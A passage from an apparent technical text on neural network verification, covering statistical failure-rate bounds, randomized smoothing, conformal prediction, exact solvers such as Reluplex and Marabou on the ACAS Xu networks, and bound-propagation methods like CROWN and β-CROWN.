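Random sampling avoids the question of thoroughness by supporting a weaker claim, that failures are rare. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

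(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

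A tester who reported a failure rate "below 13.9 per cent" after twenty clean tests of the toy network, as in the first row, would be right, because the true rate is just under 4 per cent. The last row is impractical for most systems, because three billion trials would take 95 years at one trial a second.

The figure of 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. Whatever the true failure rate, a tester who uses the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting a clean run and stating a limit that is too low. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent changes the limit to about 6.9/n, so establishing the same limit takes a little over twice as many trials. A limit ten times lower, at the same confidence level, takes ten times as many trials.

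The derivation also assumes a reliable verdict on each of the 3,000 trials, which brings back the oracle problem. A metamorphic relation can supply the verdicts automatically, but the bound then applies only to violations of the relation, not to wrong answers in general. The system must also stay the same. If developers retrain a network on the failures, they need a fresh sample, because the old tests have helped to shape the network and passing them no longer supports the bound.

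If some trials fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a lower and an upper limit on p. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out its equations. For x failures in n trials and a confidence level of 1 − α, the limits p_low and p_high solve

Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) p_lowᵏ (1 − p_low)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2,

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p_highᵏ (1 − p_high)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2.

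C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The lower bound, p_low, is so small that x or more failures would be surprising, and the upper bound, p_high, is so large that x or fewer would be. With 3 failures in 3,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.1 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent, so the true rate could easily be twice the observed rate.

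With no failures, the second equation gives p_high = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95 per cent confidence. This is higher than 3/n because the interval divides the 5 per cent risk of error between its two ends, while the earlier formula assigns all of it to the upper limit. Both are correct, but anyone comparing two test reports needs to know which formula the testers used. Nazeri and colleagues, who apply the interval to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer, point out that its lower limit stays at zero until a failure is observed. For very rare failures, that can take an enormous number of samples.

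### Randomized smoothing

Counting failures on random inputs cannot rule out a failure close to a particular image. Cohen and colleagues showed that sampling can still support a worst-case guarantee if developers change the classifier. Their method, randomized smoothing, builds on work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who had proved weaker guarantees.

It starts with any classifier f and an input x. A program makes many copies of x and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

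g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

Suppose f gives the leading label to noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same label to every input closer to x than the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the probability below it. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

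The proof looks for the classifier that would be easiest to fool. If an attacker shifts x by some change δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the proportions of f's answers can move. Of all classifiers that give the leading label to 90 per cent of the original cloud, the worst is one whose boundary between labels is a flat surface at right angles to δ. To leave 90 per cent of the cloud on one side, this surface must be 1.28 standard deviations from x, which is a distance of 0.64. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the share that keeps its label is

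Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability below z on the standard bell curve. A shift of 0.3 leaves about 75 per cent. A shift of 0.64 puts the centre of the cloud exactly on the boundary and leaves 50 per cent, and after that another label can win. Any other f with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how f works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible from p alone.

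Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certification program relies on sampling. It first runs f on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in most of the experiments, to guess the leading label. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get that label and computes a lower confidence limit for p. If the limit is above one half, the program puts it into the formula and returns the label with a radius. Otherwise it abstains. At 99.9 per cent confidence, a count of 90,300 out of 100,000 gives a lower limit of about 0.90. Because the tester generates the noise, the trials are independent and come from a known distribution, which removes the main doubt about ordinary sampling.

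Because the method only has to run f, it worked on networks far too large for the exact verifiers of the time. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with a thousand possible labels. For each radius they reported the version of the classifier with the best noise level:

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
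| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy. The base network also has to be trained on noisy images, or it will misclassify most of the copies. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12 per cent of photographs. Using more copies increases the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence limit caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

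The guarantee applies to g, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys f has proved nothing about the deployed system. The guarantee also measures distance differently from the robustness property described earlier, which allowed every pixel to change by up to ε = 0.01. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, such changes add up to an ℓ₂ distance of at most 0.28, which is within a radius of 0.64. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the distance can reach 3.9. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, which permits a larger σ. This helps, but the figures in the table were for ImageNet photographs, and only 12 per cent of those had a certified radius of at least 3.0.

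Later work has improved several parts of the method. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how some researchers obtained larger radii by training the base network on adversarial examples as well as noise, and how others chose σ to maximise the radius. With noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, the method can certify regions that are not balls. The overview also reports a series of negative results. For language models, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing requires several runs for each prompt and applies largely to classification, and that a smoothed model can do no better than the original does on altered prompts. Their own certificates require less computation but cover only random changes to a prompt, not changes that an adversary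 selects.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. Suppose a developer has 999 labelled images that were not used in training. For each one, the developer computes a score that is high when the network gave the true label a low probability, then sorts the scores and notes the 900th smallest. For a new image, the program returns every label whose score is no higher than that value. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This holds for any network, but a poor one produces large, unhelpful sets. The 90 per cent is an average over images and over the choice of sample, so the sets may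 contain the true label 99 per cent of the time for common cases but only 50 per cent for a rare disease.

### When the inputs in use differ from the sample

The 3/n limit, the Clopper-Pearson interval and conformal prediction all assume that the inputs in use resemble those in the sample, and the error can be large if they do not. Suppose a driving network always fails in dense fog, and the test sample is drawn from a collection in which one image in 10,000 shows dense fog. A sample of 3,000 images then has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. If the network passes every test, the tester correctly concludes that it fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs like those tested. If a customer then uses the network on a coast where one image in 100 shows dense fog, it will fail on at least 1 per cent of the images there, ten times the stated limit.

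Testers can reduce this risk by sampling each condition separately and stating a limit for each. They need about 3,000 trials in fog without a failure to support a limit of 0.1 per cent, and as many again for each other condition, such as snow or low sun. They also have to think of the conditions in advance. Monitoring the system in use can reveal that the inputs have changed, but a comparison based on brightness or location may miss changes that affect the network.

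Adversaries are harder to guard against because they choose their inputs, so the probability of an input no longer matters. Someone who wants the toy network to fail can enter (10, 0) every time. Even a true failure rate of one in a billion offers no protection if an attacker can find a failing input, and gradient search is designed to find them. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee, because an altered image is no longer typical of the group that supplied the scores.

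Randomized smoothing protects against any change an adversary makes within the certified radius, but guarantees nothing beyond it. A one-pixel shift of a sharp edge exceeds the radius of 0.64 in the example, since changing a single value from 0 to 1 is already a distance of 1.0. Each certificate also applies to only one input, so the 500 test photographs that Cohen and colleagues certified provide no radius for the next photograph a camera takes. The system has to run the certification again for each new photograph while it is in use, and even then the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

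## Exact proof for small networks, and why it is hard

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its sum through, or off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to maximise. Exact verifiers use this to determine whether a property holds for every allowed input.

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

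h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. Two units have four on/off patterns:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | 2x₁ | 2, where x₁ = 1 |
| on | off | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≥ −x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 0 | 0 |

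Every allowed input belongs to at least one row, so the largest possible output is 2 and the property holds. If the property had been y ≤ 1.5, the input (1, 0) would have been a counterexample.

Each row is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Here the inequalities describe a triangle, and a linear formula on a triangle always reaches its largest value at a corner. Known algorithms solve much larger linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the difficulty comes from the number of rows.

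### Splitting cases only when necessary

A solver searches for a counterexample. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues give each unit two variables, b for the sum it receives and f for its output. The example becomes

b₁ = x₁ + x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = x₁ − x₂, f₂ = ReLU(b₂), y = f₁ + f₂, y ≥ 2.5,

together with the limits on x₁ and x₂. Everything here is linear except the two ReLU equations, and each of those is a choice between two linear cases:

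(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a method for solving problems that combine logical choices with mathematical constraints. In an SMT solver, one program makes the choices and another checks whether the resulting constraints, which are linear here, have a solution.

The simplest strategy is to choose a case for every unit and then solve the remaining linear problem, which reproduces the table above. Lazy splitting postpones the choices. If the solver assumes that h₁ is off, then y = f₂, which cannot exceed 2, so it can reject this case without deciding whether h₂ is on. If h₁ is on, it has to try both cases for h₂, which makes three cases instead of four. Lazy splitting avoids much more work in a large network, because a contradiction found after deciding 20 of 300 units rules out every pattern of the other 280 at once.

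The Reluplex algorithm postpones splitting even further. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps all the equations true while it corrects variables that are outside their limits. Reluplex also lets f differ from ReLU(b) for a while. Suppose it is looking for a counterexample to the false property y ≤ 1.5, starting with every variable at zero. One possible run is:

1. It raises y to 1.5, and f₁ has to rise to 1.5 as well.
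2. Since b₁ is still 0, it raises b₁ to 1.5 to match f₁. This pushes x₁ up to 1.5.
3. The limit for x₁ is 1, so it lowers x₁ to 1 and raises x₂ to 0.5, which leaves their sum unchanged.
4. Now b₂ is 0.5 but f₂ is 0. Raising f₂ to 0.5 brings y to 2.

All the constraints now hold, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, and the algorithm found it without splitting any cases. Katz and colleagues' implementation splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. If it finds that b must be positive, the unit is on and needs no split. In the experiments described below, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the others.

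### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose we know that a unit's sum b lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. A binary variable z can then represent the unit's mode:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ uz, f ≤ b − l(1 − z), z = 0 or 1.

When z = 1, the last inequality becomes f ≤ b. Together with f ≥ b, this gives f = b, and the unit is on. When z = 0, the third inequality becomes f ≤ 0, so f = 0 and b cannot be positive. For h₁ in the example, l = −2 and u = 2.

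Only undecided units need a binary variable. If x₁ ranged from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, both sums would be at least 0.1, so both units would always be on and the problem would be a single linear program.

The solver usually begins by letting each z take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, the maximum y in this program is 3, because a fractional z lets the unit output more than it really can. Since 3 is above 2.5, the question is still open, so the solver fixes z₁ at 0 and then at 1, and goes through the same three cases as before.

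The choice of l and u affects the solver's speed. With −1,000 and 1,000 in place of −2 and 2, the encoding would still be correct, but the first linear program would give 1,001 as the largest y. Exact solvers therefore benefit from fast methods for approximating each unit's range. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes an equivalent encoding and notes that suitable limits are guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input.

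### How the cases multiply

Each extra unit can double the number of patterns, because every existing pattern may occur with the new unit on or off. Ten units have up to 1,024 patterns, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many of these patterns may be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit has a straight line that separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off. n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, so 300 units produce no more than 45,151 patterns. But the number of patterns can double with each added unit if the number of inputs grows too. For example, if a network has n inputs that can each be positive or negative, and its units are ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂), …, ReLU(xₙ), then all 2ⁿ patterns occur.

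### NP-completeness

Probably no algorithm can always avoid this growth. The general problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time, given the right hint. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and finding one would yield such an algorithm for every problem in NP.

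Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used a satisfying input as the hint, since it can be checked by running the network on it, but they had not shown that whenever a satisfying input exists, there is one with few enough digits to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLU units, which takes one bit per unit. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

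To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, both teams translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer for the translation. Each of the n logical variables becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The output is

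y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ).

For each clause j, tⱼ is the sum of its three terms, where a plain variable x contributes x and a negated one contributes 1 − x. For example, "A or not B or C" gives t = a + (1 − b) + c. The question in the specification is whether y can equal n/2.

The expression in square brackets is the distance from xᵢ to ½. Its maximum is ½, which it reaches only when xᵢ is 0 or 1, so the brackets add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the network subtracts 1 for each false clause, meaning a clause whose three terms are all 0. So y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula can be made true. A fast algorithm for verifying networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

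The other gap in the original proof concerned the need to force inputs to be 0 or 1. For a small number ε, Katz and colleagues required

0 ≤ ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε,

which they intended to hold only for x close to 0 or 1. But x = ½ makes the expression zero and passes. If every input is ½, every tⱼ is 1.5 and every clause counts as true, so the construction would have declared every formula satisfiable. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues corrected this error in an extended version of their paper.

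Simplifying the network does not generally remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-complete with one hidden layer and one output, and also when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Restricting the inputs to a box, the shape of the set of images in a local robustness property, doesn't help either, because the inputs in the construction above already form a box.

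No complete verifier can guarantee polynomial running time on all networks unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. This result concerns the worst case as networks grow and does not determine how long any particular network will take to verify. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles and have an input for every logical variable, whereas a network trained on five sensor readings may be much easier to verify. The result also does not limit incomplete verifiers.

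Proving a property is probably often harder than refuting it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof has to cover every case. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the proofs from one leading verifier, Marabou, can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

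In 2017, researchers could only find out how hard real networks were to verify by trying some. According to *Reluplex*, the specialised tools of the time handled very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tried their method on the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier. Each has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the 3/n rule would only support a failure rate below 1 in 500,000 for encounters like those simulated.

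They first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had a solution, with a four-hour limit on each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT solved two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three within about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. The comparison may understate what mixed-integer programming could do, because the encoding for Gurobi used a very large constant where tight values of l and u would have helped.

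The main experiment covered ten properties. These are the results for seven of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours | 372,903 |
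| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Slower intruder ahead and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |

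Reluplex proved each of the other three properties on a single network, taking between 5 and 28 hours for each. Across all ten properties, it settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property in about ten days of computing.

For the rule about an approaching intruder, the program made an average of 1,240 splits per network, which took about 11 minutes. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the program never had to examine most of them separately. The largest number of splits in force at once averaged no more than 69 for any of the properties.

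Proof times varied widely among networks of the same size, partly because the properties covered different sets of inputs. The approaching-intruder rule covers a narrow range of distances and directions. The strong-turn property, which timed out, covers every direction and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Tests of local robustness on one network show the effect more clearly. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice did not change within a distance of 0.01 from one input, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1.

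These proofs depended on rounded computer arithmetic. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

### Marabou and later solvers

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a different default method. It adds up how far the units' outputs are from their correct values and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it has to split, it chooses the unit that affects this total most. It also recalculates the limits on every layer each time it reaches a new case. The new version was at least ten times as fast as an early one on 263 of 745 queries from four applications, and typically needed about a tenth of the memory. Users can also have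 Marabou simplify a query and pass it to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program.

Marabou accepts more kinds of network than Reluplex did. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists eleven sets of problems that Marabou's developers entered, including ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 weights and biases each, and image classifiers with several million. Wu and colleagues describe a robot-navigation system in which Marabou's exact search detected infinite loops, where the robot keeps returning to the same state, in cases where gradient-based methods had found none.

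Marabou can also produce a certificate for a separate program to check, so the result depends less on Marabou's own arithmetic. For the network at the start of this section, the certificate would have an entry for each of the three cases. When both units are on, adding their equations gives y = 2x₁, and twice the limit x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The entry only needs to list the multipliers, and a checker can repeat the sum. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million cases in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 per cent of the cases, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest.

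*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a modern solver for logical choices. When a case fails, the program uses the proof to identify which choices caused the contradiction, and never tries that combination again. In the example, the failure of "h₁ off" would establish that h₁ must be on. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format, and more than 99 per cent of them passed an independent checker. It returned a wrong answer to one query, and the proof could be used to identify the steps that could have caused the error. The proofs do not yet cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search.

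ACAS Xu is still a standard test. Ladner and colleagues list 186 queries on the 45 networks for the 2026 competition, with a combined time limit of six hours, or just under two minutes per query on average. Marabou did not enter, but entrants still used both of the encodings described above. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming with tight limits for smaller networks, and NeuralSAT combines SMT-style case-splitting with learning from failed cases.

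Marabou also remains in use outside competitions. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used it in a case study of a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. For every concentration c up to the safe limit, the dose f(c) has to satisfy

c + k·f(c) ≤ safe limit,

where k is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose for the patient. This condition is linear in c and f(c), so Marabou can check it. The way the body absorbs and clears the drug over time is not linear, and Sirman and colleagues had to reason about it separately in Rocq, a proof assistant.

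## Bounding what a network can output

Abstract interpretation, originally a technique for ordinary programs, replaces the exact set of values a system can produce with a simpler set that contains it. Incomplete verifiers use it to get their coarser descriptions of a network.

The example from the previous section shows the difference between the two sets. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the network computes

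h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂,

and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that it can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and nowhere in this triangle is the sum more than 2. For a large network the exact shape is far too complicated to compute, so a verifier surrounds it with something simpler.

The verifier runs the network on sets of values instead of single numbers. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which a user defines a network once and can then evaluate it on exact numbers, rounded numbers, intervals or linear bounds.

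### Interval arithmetic

The simplest surrounding shape is a box, which has a separate lower and upper limit for each value. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these limits one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For a layer with weights W and biases b, this gives

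l_out = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u_out = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the program simply applies it to both limits.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is above 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

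The bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The box therefore includes the corner (2, 2), which no input can produce, since h₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1.

IBP takes very little compute, roughly as much as running the network twice, but its errors build up. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a further layer that adds x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but IBP returns −4 to 4. The excess can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

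### Linear bounds

To preserve the connection between h₁ and h₂, a verifier can bound each unit by a formula instead of a number. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. With l = −2 and u = 2 it is z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

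The x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic did not account for. The result matches that of the first linear program in the mixed-integer method described earlier, but it took only a few additions and no solver. It is still above 2.5.

CROWN extends this calculation to deeper networks by working backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. To get an upper bound, it replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes each unit's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, collects the terms and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. If each input has its own fixed range, the final formula is largest when inputs with positive coefficients are at their upper limits and the others are at their lower limits.

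This method takes more computation and memory than IBP. The program needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, and computing tight values for them requires separate backward passes. It also has to store the coefficients, which can take as much memory as the weights.

### Optimising the slopes

The upper line is fixed once l and u are known, but the program can choose the slope α of the lower line, and the best choice depends on the property it is trying to prove. If both units in the example have the same slope, adding their lower lines gives y ≥ 2αx₁. To prove that y is never negative, the program should choose α = 0, which gives y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives only y ≥ −2. To prove that y is never less than 2x₁, it should choose α = 1, which gives exactly that bound. Choosing α = 0 would give only y ≥ 0, which can be as much as 2 below 2x₁.

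α-CROWN gives each unit its own slope and improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong. The cost is a series of backward passes instead of one, and a great deal of memory, since the program keeps separate slopes for each quantity it bounds. The optimisation does nothing for y ≤ 2.5, because that bound uses only upper lines.

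### Branch and bound

To get a bound below 3, the verifier has to use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one until all are settled. In the example, it goes through the same three cases as the exact solver but settles each with a short substitution instead of a linear program. With h₁ off, y is at most 2. With h₁ on, y is at most (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier also splits on h₂. Then y is either x₁ + x₂ or 2x₁, both at most 2, so y ≤ 2.5 holds in all three cases.

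*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The program keeps a queue of unsettled cases, takes one, and bounds the network's output for it. If the bound proves the property, the program drops the case. Otherwise, it picks an undecided unit, splits the case in two on that unit, and adds both smaller cases to the queue. If the queue becomes empty, the property holds.

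But splitting does not automatically tighten the bounds. Suppose the program computes a lower bound on y for the case where both units are on. In that case y = 2x₁, and the smallest value of 2x₁ on the whole square is −2, which is worse than the bound of 0 available before the split. Inputs with x₁ = −1 do not belong to this case, but the formula 2x₁ does not exclude them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain bound propagation treats each neuron separately and cannot take into account the conditions that define a case.

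β-CROWN adds the conditions to the formula. Both sums are at least zero in this case, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of either can only lower the result:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), with β₁ and β₂ at least 0.

Setting both multipliers to 1 makes the right-hand side zero, and the bound is exact again. The program searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent while it adjusts the slopes. The multipliers also make the method complete for ReLU networks, because it can then exactly bound any case in which every unit is decided.

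All of these steps are matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can carry out for thousands of cases at once. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, raising the maximum number of cases handled at a time from 512 to 4,096 increased the number processed in ten rounds from 6,236 to 49,888, and memory use from 212 to 1,537 megabytes. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods, is fast largely because of this parallel search. It can also branch on units other than ReLU, such as the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh.

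Parallel hardware does not remove the worst case, in which every split doubles the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on rules of thumb to choose splits and discard cases. Ren and colleagues skipped some of the steps. Each split along a path usually improves the bound, so their program fixes several units at once, checks whether that settles the case, and then searches for the point where the bound first became good enough. On 500 problems from two image collections, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

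Cutting planes also reduce the number of splits. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for every combination of values the network can produce but excludes some impossible ones that the bounds allow. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is true in all four on/off patterns, and it gives y ≤ 2 with no splitting. The lines for the separate units do not imply this inequality, because it depends on how the two units behave together. Finding useful inequalities without much computation is difficult. BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, derives them from combinations of on/off choices it examined during the search.

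A verifier also needs good counterexamples, or it may go on splitting a problem whose property is false. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, search for the worst output with constraints that describe a ReLU exactly. One standard way to write them for a unit with sum b and output f is

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f(f − b) = 0.

Any solution the search finds corresponds to a real run of the network, even if it is not the worst one. The worst case therefore lies between the worst run found and the proven bound. The search can stop when these two are close enough. In tests on image classifiers, these searches came much closer to the proven bounds than projected gradient descent did.

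### Tighter shapes for round input sets

The methods so far suit inputs that form a box, but do much worse when the specification limits the ℓ₂ distance, the straight-line distance that randomized smoothing also uses. Suppose the inputs in the example fill a disc of radius 1 instead of a square. The pairs (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) then fill a disc of radius √2, or about 1.41. α-CROWN encloses this disc in a square whose corners are 2 away from the centre, and its lines have to hold at those corners even though no input reaches them. With n values instead of two, the corners are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball is, or 32 times as far for 1,024 values.

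An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, added an axis-aligned ellipsoid to the box. This helps, but a layer's weights usually tilt and stretch the set of values, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid drawn around a long, thin, tilted one leaves a lot of empty space. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the tilted shape itself, as the set of all Wx + b for x in the previous layer's shape. The exact condition for a valid bound on this set involves a large, dense matrix and would be too slow to enforce, so they use a stricter condition on sums of the matrix's entries, which a graphics processor can evaluate quickly. They also let the program choose the slopes of its bounds, whereas SDP-CROWN took them from α-CROWN.

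These are their results for one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each branch-and-bound search had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Method | Images classified correctly and proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 5% | 2.3 s |
| β-CROWN, with branch and bound | 24% | 104.6 s |
| BICCOS, with cutting planes as well | 25% | 103.9 s |
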